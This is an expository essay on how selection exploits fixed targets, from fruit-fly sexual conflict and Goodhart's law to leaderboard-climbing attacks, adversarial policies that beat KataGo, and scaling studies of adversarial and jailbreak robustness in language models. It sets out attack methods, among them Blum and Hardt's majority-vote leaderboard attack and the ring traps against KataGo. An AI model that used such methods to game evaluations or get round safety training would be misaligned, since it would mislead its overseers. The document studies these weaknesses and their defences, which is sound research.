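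The version in which only actors evolved is the clearest test of a fixed policy. The reactors' policy had evolved over 150,000 generations of contact with manipulative actors, yet the actors still evolved ways to do better once that policy stopped changing. The version in which only reactors evolved shows that the network was not too crude to respond correctly, because it could do so when the actors stayed the same. During coevolution, the continuing arrival of new appearances kept the reactors from the optimum.

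### Rice's experiment on fruit flies

Enquist and colleagues regard biologist William Rice's experiment, published in *Nature* in 1996, as the strongest evidence that conflict keeps real animals away from equilibrium. Rice stopped female fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) from evolving while males kept evolving, much as Enquist's team later did with its reactors.

Male fruit flies gain by mating often, including with females that have already mated, but extra matings can harm the female. Rice and Holland describe how proteins in a male's seminal fluid make a female less likely to mate again and cause her to release eggs sooner. The fluid is also toxic, so the more of it she receives, the sooner she dies. A male loses little if she dies after laying his eggs, because another male would probably have fathered her later offspring.

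Rice used specially constructed chromosomes to make almost all of a male's genes pass from father to son. In each generation, he mated the males with females that had not evolved alongside them. Each generation began with about 800 males and 600 females, according to *Females And Males May Continually Coevolve In An Antagonistic Dance* (1996), a news release from Rice's university, UC Santa Cruz. Rice then selected 800 sons with the right genetic constitution from thousands of offspring and repeated the procedure. The experiment ran for 41 two-week generations, or more than eighteen months.

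After 30 generations, the males' fitness, which Rice measured by the number of sons they contributed to the next generation, had risen by 24%. They were better at mating with females that had already mated, and their sperm fertilised a larger share of the eggs when the females later mated with competitors. More of the females died early, and the males' seminal fluid seems to have become more toxic. Rice expected that females in nature would have evolved a way to make the fluid less harmful.

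The result resembles what happened to the reactors whose evolution had stopped, but it fits the definition of exploitation less neatly, because the higher death rate among females could have either of two causes. A seminal protein may cause a female to lay eggs sooner than is good for her, in which case the male is exploiting a response of her body. Or the fluid may simply damage her tissues, which is poisoning and doesn't depend on any mistaken response.

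The experiment stopped females from evolving, but it also removed another limit on male evolution. Many genes are active in both sexes, and a version that benefits sons may harm daughters. Selection in daughters normally keeps such versions from spreading. Rice's males passed their genes only to sons, so this limit disappeared. *Reproductive Behaviour Evolves Rapidly When Intralocus Sexual Conflict Is Removed*, which reports work using the same procedure, explains that the procedure releases males from both the contest between male traits and female defences and the conflict over shared genes. Some of the 24% gain could therefore have occurred even if females had never been able to evolve defences. The figure does not measure how much males gained from the halt in female evolution alone.

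Later experiments have supported the gain to males more consistently than the harm to females. In *Expression divergence in response to sex-biased selection*, chromosomes passed from father to son increased males' mating success after 100 generations. But *Evolution of mate-harm, longevity and behaviour in male fruit flies* cites a more recent study that used Rice's approach and found no evolution of greater harm, and another that altered the sex ratio and found no change in how harmful males were. In its own experiment, however, males evolved to be more harmful in one set of populations and less harmful in another, depending on the level of sexual conflict.

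Research on nematode worms is similarly mixed. *Natural and experimental evolution of sexual conflict within Caenorhabditis nematodes* compared males that had evolved under strong competition for mates to males that had evolved without it. Males from the competitive populations mated for nearly four times as long, and the hermaphrodites exposed to them died much more often, but the increase in harm appeared in only two of the three experimental populations. The paper also cites work in which females evolved longer lifespans under fairly similar conditions, which suggests they can develop some resistance if free to evolve.

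These experiments make it likely that males can gain quickly when females do not change. They do not show that this always harms females, so Rice's result is better evidence that a fixed target can be exploited than that it must be. The frozen-network simulation isolates the effect of a fixed policy better, but only in an artificial population.

### What a reasoning agent could change

Neither a fruit fly nor a simulated reactor can think about its situation, but a reasoning agent could try to remove one of the three conditions that Enquist and colleagues consider necessary for manipulation to evolve: a conflict of interest, a target that decides after observing the other side, and a large range of possible variants.

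Experiments on monogamy suggest that reducing the conflict between mates can make males less harmful. If two flies mate only with each other for life, a male who shortens his mate's life also loses offspring. *Precopulatory but not postcopulatory male reproductive traits diverge* describes an experiment in which Holland and Rice imposed monogamy on fruit flies. The males evolved to be less harmful, and the population reproduced more successfully. Females from populations that were not monogamous were more resistant to harm, which suggests that resistance declines when females no longer need it.

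Critics proposed that inbreeding or accidental selection in the laboratory had produced these results. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally Enforced Monogamy*, accept that the criticisms are reasonable in principle but conclude from a quantitative analysis that they do not hold. Rice and Holland were defending their own experiment, and not every later experiment has produced such a broad effect. The more recent study of mating systems found, as its title indicates, that male traits used before copulation diverged but those used afterwards did not.

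The Game of Presence shows how an agent might do something similar. Suppose the reactor could arrange for each actor to receive half of the reactor's own payoff, instead of an amount that grows with effort. An actor that drew an effort of 0.5 would receive 0.125, and one that drew 0.8 would receive 0.08. Selection would remove the manipulative appearance without the reactor recognising it. This requires control over what the variants gain, which an employer may have through a salesman's commission. A host bird has no such control over what a cuckoo gains.

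An agent could instead decide before it observes anything. Enquist and colleagues give the example of an animal's sex, which in most species is settled early in life, before other individuals can influence it. But an agent that decides in advance also gives up useful information. Suppose that the actor is present half the time and that, when it is absent, an effort of x lowers the reactor's payoff by x² and brings no benefit. A reactor that cannot tell whether the actor is there does best with an effort of 0.25, which gives it an average payoff of 0.0625. One that can tell, and responds correctly, averages 0.125. Even if actors manipulate the second reactor into an effort of 0.8 whenever they are present, it still averages 0.08. It would be better off not looking only if they could draw an effort above about 0.85.

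A reasoning agent may knowingly accept some exploitation in order to stay informed. Rice and Holland make a similar point about language in their earlier paper. A person who needs information from others cannot avoid hearing attempts to persuade, just as a female fly cannot receive sperm without also receiving seminal fluid. They speculate that listeners evolved to evaluate what they hear by logic instead of emotion because this made them harder to persuade against their interests.

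The range of variants is harder to control, because mutation and invention produce new ones without the agent's consent. But the agent can let fewer differences affect its decision. If an examiner has every answer typed before he marks it, handwriting cannot influence him. Length, vocabulary and tone still can, and he cannot remove every difference between the answers without making them impossible to mark.

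A reactor could also limit how strongly it responds. If its effort never exceeded 0.5, it could respond to every appearance in the set without losing anything to an exaggerated one. The network's common output stage gave it a weak form of this protection. A limit works well in the game because the best response never changes. It is less useful to a parent feeding its chicks, because the right amount of food depends on how hungry they are. A limit low enough to prevent all exploitation would sometimes leave a hungry chick unfed.

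A more selective approach is to rely on features that variants cannot easily change. Enquist and colleagues give an example from their unpublished observations of fighting cichlid fish. Early in a fight, the fish display body colours that differ greatly between closely related species, as one would expect if new displays keep replacing old ones. Later they beat their tails and wrestle with their mouths, and these behaviours vary little between species. The researchers believe these behaviours evolved because they accurately measure strength. A weak fish may gain from a mutation that changes its colours, but it would need to become stronger to win at mouth wrestling. An agent that understood this difference could give less weight to easily altered features before any variant exploited them, if it could tell which features those were.

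## How many trials it takes to exploit a more accurate agent

An agent that gives less weight to easily altered features will be exploitable in fewer ways, but probably still in some. How much this protects it depends on how many more trials selection then needs to exploit it. Depending on the kind of error, halving a target's errors may only double the number of trials, or may multiply it by more than 20,000. For simplicity, we assume throughout that the target's policy stays the same while the search runs.

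### Rare openings

Suppose each variant independently has a probability p of hitting an opening. The chance that n variants all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one variant in 1,000 hits, then 1,000 trials give a 63% chance of success, and about 3,000 trials give a 95% chance. If the target improves until only one variant in 10,000 hits, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 trials, ten times as many.

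How much this protects the target depends on how many trials the process can run. If it can run only 100, the improvement cuts its chance of success from 9.5% to 1%, and the target will probably be safe. If it tests 1,000 new variants every year indefinitely, the improvement only increases the time needed for a 95% chance of success from three years to thirty.

The probability p is the share of generated variants that hit an opening. It may be much higher than the target's ordinary error rate because mutation produces unfamiliar inputs. It can also be lower, because mutation usually alters existing variants only slightly and may not yet reach an opening that is very unlike all of them, however badly the target would respond to it. Closely related variants also tend to fail together, so 1,000 trials of them are less likely to find an opening than 1,000 independent trials.

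### Graded errors

Many targets rate variants instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Suppose a judge rates essays, and each rating is the essay's true quality plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of s. The errors average out over all the essays, but they tend to be positive among the winners, because an essay is more likely to come top if the judge overrates it.

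*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero. If the estimates have a spread of one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

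With n equally good variants, the judge overrates the winner by about s√(2 ln n). If s halves, √(2 ln n) must double to keep this overrating the same, so ln n must quadruple and the number of variants must rise from n to n⁴. A process that tested 100 variants would now need to test 100 million.

That formula is accurate only for very large n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares ways of estimating the largest of n normal draws, treats it as an upper bound and finds it badly inaccurate for small samples. For 100 variants, the formula gives 3.03s, while the true average is about 2.51s. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the average. Solving it numerically shows that the process needs about 2.2 million variants after s halves. Halving s again would raise this to about 10²³.

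The number of trials rises steeply because large errors are rare when errors are normally distributed. After s halves, an error that was 2.5 times the spread is five times the spread, and errors of that size are about 22,000 times rarer. Against this kind of target, a modest gain in accuracy can defeat a search that would still have succeeded easily if openings had become ten times rarer.

The judge is safer still if the essays differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their published figures, confirm that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Suppose that true quality is also normal, and that its spread and s are both one. On average, the winner among 100 essays will be 1.77 above the mean in quality, and the judge will overrate it by 1.77. If s falls to 0.5, the winner's quality rises to 2.24 and the overrating falls to 0.56. Halving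 the errors removes more than two-thirds of the overrating because the winner now depends more on quality and less on error.

The example also shows that an agent can overrate what it chooses without being exploited. The judge expects a better essay than he gets, but he still does far better than he would by choosing at random. His errors harm him by his own standards only if they leave him with something worse than he would otherwise have had, for instance because writers neglect their arguments to work on whatever he overrates.

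According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and one that the post's author published a year later both correct for the curse with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the essay example, this means moving each rating towards the average, and moving noisier ratings further. If s equals the spread in quality, the judge should halve the distance between every rating and the mean. His expectations will then be right on average. But if all the ratings are equally noisy, this leaves the essays in the same order, so the same essay wins. The correction helps a judge decide whether the winner is good enough to accept, but it doesn't stop selection from favouring the variants he overrates.

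Marking the winner again would help if the judge's errors came from tiredness or mood, because the second error would be independent of the first. A judge with a fixed policy would repeat its error, and the same variant would gain again.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All of this depends on the errors being normally distributed even far from the centre, where a judge has little evidence. A judge can learn almost nothing from a thousand test essays about errors that occur once in two million.

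Suppose instead that the errors follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer. After s halves, a process that tested 100 variants needs to test about 800 to find one that the judge overrates by as much as before. If doubling the size makes an error four times rarer, it needs about 400. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed because the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Two judges could have the same spread of errors on ordinary essays but differ in how quickly large errors become rarer. After the same improvement in accuracy, selection would then need over 20,000 times as many trials against one judge and eight times as many against the other.

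The tails also affect how good the winners really are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They treat a variant's score as its true value plus an independent error, and consider the variants that score above a threshold. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and true value has sufficiently lighter tails, the average true value of these variants falls back to that of the whole population as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

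The most likely cause of a very high score depends on whether quality or error more readily produces extreme values. If errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error is a more likely explanation than exceptional quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually means that both are high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, roughly estimate how selective a judge can safely be. Beyond that point, higher scores may go with lower quality. If scores and true quality have a correlation of 0.99 and the errors are normal, their formula implies that scores remain informative among the winners until the judge keeps only about the best one in 50 billion. If the errors instead have thick enough tails, they warn against keeping fewer than the top 14% at the same correlation. With such tails, safely selecting the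 top 1%, comparable to picking the best of 100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The contrast between light and heavy tails is less clear when errors are related to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. When both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selection still raises quality without limit. The paper also constructs a case where errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones occur mostly where quality is lowest. As the required score rises in this case, quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. For example, doubling a high required score cuts expected quality to a quarter if the tail exponent is three, and to a sixteenth if it is five.

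El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worst case in which errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting ever more strictly for the score lowers quality without limit, because the errors have the thickest tail where quality is worst. Their case is artificial, but dance flies show how such a relationship could arise, since a female with undeveloped eggs can inflate her abdomen to look ready to lay. When the worst variants also have the most to gain from an error, a judge cannot use the size of his errors or the shape of their tail to conclude that he is safe.

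How often real judges have heavy-tailed errors has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues sampled reward models, which score text for training language models, and found mostly light-tailed scores on the text they tested, but errors could still be heavy-tailed elsewhere.

### Keeping partial successes

So far, we have treated each variant as a fresh attempt. But blind selection usually builds on earlier successes, which changes the number of trials needed far more than most gains in accuracy do.

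*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes an illustration by the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey typing at random must produce the 28-character line "Methinks it is like a weasel". With 27 keys, for the letters and a space, it would need about 27²⁸ attempts, or roughly 10⁴⁰. If each correct character is kept once typed, the monkey needs an average of 27 keystrokes per character, or 756 in all.

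Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, work out the general case. Guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K takes an average of Kᴸ rounds if every letter is guessed again each round. If the guesser keeps the correct letters and guesses only the rest, it takes roughly K ln L rounds. After r rounds, any given letter is right with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ʳ, the same formula as for rare openings, and the word is complete when the last letter is guessed correctly. In their main example, a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40 takes about 390 rounds, although the number of possible words has more than 32,000 digits.

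In this model, someone tells the guesser which letters are correct. A selecting process doesn't get that information, because a variant does better or worse as a whole. A mutation can also spoil a feature that was already right. A simple search algorithm shows that these differences matter surprisingly little. It starts with a random string of n features, each right or wrong. At every step it flips each feature with probability 1/n and keeps the new string unless it does worse than the old one.

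*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short proof that this search is fast when every correct feature adds to the score. If w of the n features are wrong, the chance of correcting exactly one of them and changing nothing else is at least w/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the next improvement takes at most en/w trials on average. Summing these averages for 100 features gives at most about 1,410 trials to get every feature right. Guessing all 100 afresh each time would take an average of 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰. For larger n, the search time grows roughly as en ln n, according to *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014).

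The advantage disappears if partial successes are not rewarded. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) analyses a search that changes one feature at a time but is rewarded only once it comes within a certain distance of a perfect match. If that requires a fixed proportion of correct features greater than one half, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features, of which 75 must be correct before any reward, the paper's formula gives about 11 million trials. Drawing all 100 at random each time would reach 75 in about 3.5 million, so building on previous variants does not help when nothing distinguishes the promising ones. If each correct feature is rewarded, a search can get all 100 right in about 1,400 trials.

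How much greater accuracy protects an agent depends on whether the agent rewards incomplete traps. The trap in the earlier example needs three features, each of which arises once in 100 trials. If the target becomes more discerning, each feature has to be more exact and might arise only once in 1,000 trials. Selection then needs about 3,000 trials instead of 300 if every feature brings some gain, but about a billion instead of a million if only the complete trap does. An agent may therefore gain more from refusing to reward near misses than from judging each feature more finely.

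### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Machine learning competitions are an example in which the target never misreads anything. Contestants try to predict hidden labels, such as whether each photograph in a set is good or bad. Hosts such as Kaggle score submissions against some of the hidden labels and publish the results on a leaderboard. Even if those labels are all correct, they are only a sample, so a submission can match them by luck without predicting any other labels better than chance.

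If contestants chose all 400 submissions in advance and were scored on 10,000 labels, a standard bound implies at least a 95% chance that every score would lie within about 2.2 percentage points of its true value. But contestants see their scores before they submit again, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone with no knowledge of the problem can exploit this feedback.

The contestant submits random guesses and keeps those that score at least half. For the final submission, the contestant labels each photograph by majority vote among the kept guesses.

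A random guess at 10,000 labels with two possible values scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Of 400 such guesses, the contestant keeps only those that score above 50%. There will be about 200 of these, with an average score of about 50.4%, so each has a 0.504 probability of being right on any one label. Of the 200 votes on that label, an average of about 100.8 will be right, which is 0.8 more than half. The standard deviation of this count is about 7.1, so the average lead over an even split is only 0.11 standard deviations, which gives the majority about a 54.5% chance of being right.

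The combined submission scores about 54.5% on the leaderboard, nine standard deviations above chance. The best of the 400 individual guesses would score only about 51.5%, and it would take around 10¹⁹ random guesses for one to reach 54.5%. On new labels, the combined submission would score 50%, because the procedure never used the photographs.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. They prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. Rounding the published scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, does not change this, because the attack works even with errors of up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels.

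The formula implies that a larger sample would help little against the majority-vote method. Quadrupling the labels to 40,000 halves the random error in each score. This is a strong defence against someone who submits independent guesses and picks the best, as the essay judge's case showed, because that person has to wait for an extreme error, and extreme errors are rare when errors are normally distributed. The majority-vote method accumulates small errors instead, so it needs only four times as many submissions, 1,600 instead of 400, to reach 54.5% again.

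### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, changes what contestants learn about their scores and leaves the labels as they are. It compares each submission's score with the contestant's best previous score and publishes the new score only if it is better by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. Contestants cannot tell a tiny improvement from a failure, so they no longer know which guesses to keep.

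One version calculates its margin from the variation in the data. For random guesses at 10,000 labels, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. A guess has roughly one chance in 13 of beating a previous score of 50% by that much. Once the best score is 50.7%, the next guess must reach 51.4%, which happens about once in 430 tries. In 400 submissions, the contestant will usually see only a few improvements, too few for a useful vote.

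Blum and Hardt also tried an attack better suited to the Ladder, in which the contestant combined only the submissions that had raised his published score. This inflated the final score no more than picking the best of the random guesses would be expected to. They prove that the mechanism's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even a large increase in submissions adds little error. No mechanism could reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n).

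The Ladder is still a fixed policy, but it resists the search because the search can no longer build on small gains. It also seems to lose little useful information. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. That contest had already shown little overfitting, which suggests that ordinary contestants do far less damage than the attack could.

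Later work found limits to the protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack for contests with unlimited submissions. The attacker adds one feature of the data at a time and notes which additions cause the published score to jump. In a test where the features were unrelated to the labels, the attack picked out ten that matched the leaderboard's sample by chance, and a model built from them fitted that sample strongly.

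*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes a simpler way to get around the Ladder. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best score, so the Ladder publishes each result and the majority-vote attack works again. According to the paper, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million labels, although the mechanism may do better in practice.

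A competition host can ban extra accounts and limit daily submissions. The host can also award prizes using labels that never affected the public scores, as Kaggle does. Few targets in nature have comparable defences. A male dance fly cannot tell which females belong to the same lineage or compare each one with the best of her ancestors.

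## Whether added intelligence removes weaknesses or adds new ones

Greater ability usually changes which inputs can affect a target, whereas so far we have assumed that a more accurate target just errs less often on the same inputs. This change may remove some errors and make others possible. For example, a male dance fly with eyes sharp enough to detect an inflated abdomen would also see colours and markings that duller-eyed males missed, and females could evolve to use those instead.

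A more capable target might have fewer weaknesses than a less capable one. It might have weaknesses that are just as harmful but take a selection process more trials to find. Or it might have different weaknesses, so that the variants that exploited the old policy fail and new ones succeed. A single test is rarely enough to distinguish these outcomes. If an old trick stops working, for example, the target may have become safer, or it may have a new weakness in place of the old one.

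### What a larger retina lets in

Enquist and colleagues gave the reactors in their Game of Presence artificial retinas of different sizes and let them evolve alongside the actors. On average, reactors with more receptors were easier for actors to manipulate.

Each added on-off receptor allows finer discrimination, but it also doubles the number of patterns that the reactor can register, and selection leaves its responses to nearly all the new ones untested. Finer sight also turns more mutations into trials, because a mutation that alters a thin stripe may change the response of a sharp eye but has no effect on one too coarse to see the stripe.

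Actors benefit from the strongest response they can reach. If unused responses have drifted to random values between 0 and 1, as in the look-up table version of the game, the strongest response to n appearances averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two appearances and 0.91 for ten. A neural network is less exposed because it generalises, so its errors on similar patterns are not independent.

Enquist and colleagues describe other ways in which added complexity can make new kinds of exploitation possible. A device that corrects one bias will have biases of its own. A more complex body has more physiological and biochemical processes that something could interfere with. An animal that can recognise patterns in time may respond to displays that vary, where a simpler animal would respond only to each separate note or movement. Enquist and colleagues also ask whether humans are less susceptible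 to manipulation than a snail. One reason for doubt is that humans, because they can read, can lose their savings to a fraudulent letter.

However, the game leaves out much of the benefit of better perception. Every actor is worth the same effort, so a reactor gains by telling actors from the background but not by telling one actor from another. In contrast, a bird that became better at telling its own eggs from a cuckoo's could stop making the error the cuckoo depends on. The simulated reactors also cannot learn during their lives, and random mutation has to adjust their networks, which becomes harder as the networks grow. The simulation therefore shows that finer perception can make exploitation easier, but not that it usually does.

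### Clever people and familiar biases

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many well-known errors of judgement were unrelated to cognitive ability among university students. These included the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it, and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. More able students were better at avoiding some other errors, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Greater cognitive ability therefore seems to remove some exploitable weaknesses but not others.

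Ability may not help people notice the errors that remain. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, studied the tendency to think biases affect other people more than oneself. Participants showed this blind spot for most of the biases tested. Those with greater cognitive ability showed it just as much and, if anything, slightly more. Participants who lacked the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

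A clever student who rates himself as less biased than average may be right if cleverness reduces the bias in question, but his ability gives him no advantage on a bias unrelated to it. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found that the blind spot was distinct from intelligence. This finding supports the claim that intelligence gives no protection more than it supports the suggestion that intelligence makes matters worse. Studies of students also cover a narrow range of ability, which tends to weaken any correlation between ability and bias.

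These findings concern exploitable weaknesses, not exploitation itself, but they weaken one step in the argument that smarter agents correct their exploitable errors. An agent has to suspect an error before it will look for one, and people who think a bias mostly affects others have little reason to look for it in themselves.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

The board game Go allows a sharper test, because researchers can measure how well a program plays and then search for opponents that beat it. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues targeted KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations,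 and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program in games against copies of KataGo whose policy was fixed. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

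The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins must come from KataGo's errors rather than from playing better Go.

KataGo lost some weaknesses as it became stronger. Wang and colleagues also tested it against a few very crude opponents, including one that played random legal moves. A version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, with search switched off, lost every game to the random player. The fully trained version was harder to beat, though the most successful crude opponent, which played random moves near the edge of the board, still won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search. None of the crude opponents did well once the fully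 trained version searched with even four visits per move.

Other weaknesses changed as KataGo improved. An adversary trained against the later version did better against that version than against the earlier one, although the later version was the stronger player. An adversary trained against the earlier version did better against the earlier version. If KataGo's further training had only removed weaknesses, anything that beat the stronger version should have done at least as well against the weaker one.

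More search made KataGo's remaining weaknesses harder to exploit. At a million visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 82%, and at ten million it fell to 72%, although each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had thrown away a winnable game at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set traps that took longer to close, averaging 8.4 moves from KataGo's decisive mistake to the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary.

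The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves, so it was not a blind process. Its training took 14% as much computing as KataGo's. A process without a model of its target would probably need far more trials. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played with KataGo since 2019. The variation in ordinary players' moves seems to have been too narrow, or too strongly guided by ideas of good play, to expose them.

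A search can find an agent's weaknesses with less information about the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which trained game-playing agents fail. It keeps a varied collection of the situations that best expose these failures and uses them to find others. It does not train an opponent or calculate gradients, and it does not depend on how the agent is built. This is closer to blind selection, although MADRID collects situations rather than a population of opponents that profit from the agent's mistakes.

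A rare weakness also has to be found only once if others can copy the method of exploiting it. The Go expert learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer. In a later game, he gave the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent, and still won.

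### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. This stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when that network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move with a slightly different version of the same trick.

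Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on networks with more than twice as much of this defensive training. One new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again by surrounding a ring. Another won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped it from recapturing. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

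KataGo's developer added positions from both adversaries to the training data. A third adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, this time with a larger, oblong ring.

To test whether adversaries would eventually run out of new ways to beat KataGo, Tseng and colleagues trained it and an adversary alternately for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. They then trained a fresh adversary against the final version, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into training that version. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. People see little difference between the various rings and defend against them about equally well, but KataGo's defences did not carry over smoothly from one ring to the next.

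The nine rounds of adversarial training made successful attacks somewhat less reliable and increased the compute needed to train them, but did not remove the weakness. At 4,096 visits, the fresh adversary won only 4% of games, and further training did not help, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high levels of search. Another adversary, which had taken part in all nine rounds and trained for longer in the last, still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. Its training used 26% as much compute as its target's.

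The researchers also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small local areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, to roughly the level of the best human players. It lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a program of this kind, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

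A likelier cause is the way these programs learn. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same habits, so both sides may share a misjudgement that neither exploits. Stronger play in such games does not correct an error that the games never expose. A human novice can learn to avoid this error from a short explanation, so a trick that beats the program can fail against a much weaker player.

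Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine-round contest, producing new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more defensive training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. Neither team's results rule this out, but the defences they tested fell well short.

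### Larger models and random changes

The versions of KataGo differ in training as well as ability, so it is hard to isolate the effect of ability. Many other neural networks come in families that have a similar design but differ in size. Size is an imperfect measure of intelligence, but larger members of a family usually perform better on ordinary tasks.

In image recognition, larger models misread altered pictures less often. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using pictures altered with patterned masks, colour shifts and other changes. They counted how often a model misread an altered picture after recognising the original. This failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The figure barely changed when the researchers controlled for the amount of training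 data.

This evidence for fewer weaknesses is weaker than it looks, because Zimmerli and colleagues used random corruption and did not search for the alterations that would work best against each model. Their failure rates are closer to the chance that a single random trial succeeds. If that chance falls from 24% to 11%, a process that tries independent variants will need about nine trials on average to succeed, instead of about four. That difference would hardly hinder a selecting process. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that future work should test whether the trend also holds for gradient-based attacks, which are tailored to the model.

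Some models were also trained to recognise the masked pictures. They learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours. People remained more than 93% accurate even on the most heavily masked pictures, although only six people took part. The best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people recognised.

How much a language model benefits from size depends on how a problem is altered. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three Llama models on a set of mathematical problems, before and after rewording them in 11 ways. The model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was more robust than the 8-billion model to every kind of change. The 405-billion model was more robust than the 70-billion model to only two kinds, and less robust to seven. With spelling errors, the failure score was 10% for the smallest model and 2% for both larger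 ones. With negation, the scores were 22%, 17% and 18%, from smallest model to largest. Some of the differences between the two larger models are only a few points and may be noise, but the results show no sign that errors fell steadily with further growth.

### Larger models and selected changes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used attacks that adapt to each model. The models they tested included ones with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The models performed simple classification tasks, and an attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify something it had previously classified correctly.

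The effect of model size varied by task. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack method succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to mislead. When models compared the lengths of two words, size seemed to make no difference. Smaller studies have been no more consistent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites one in which larger safety-trained models were harder for testers to provoke into harmful answers, and another that found no relationship within model families between size and resistance to prompts designed to bypass safety training.

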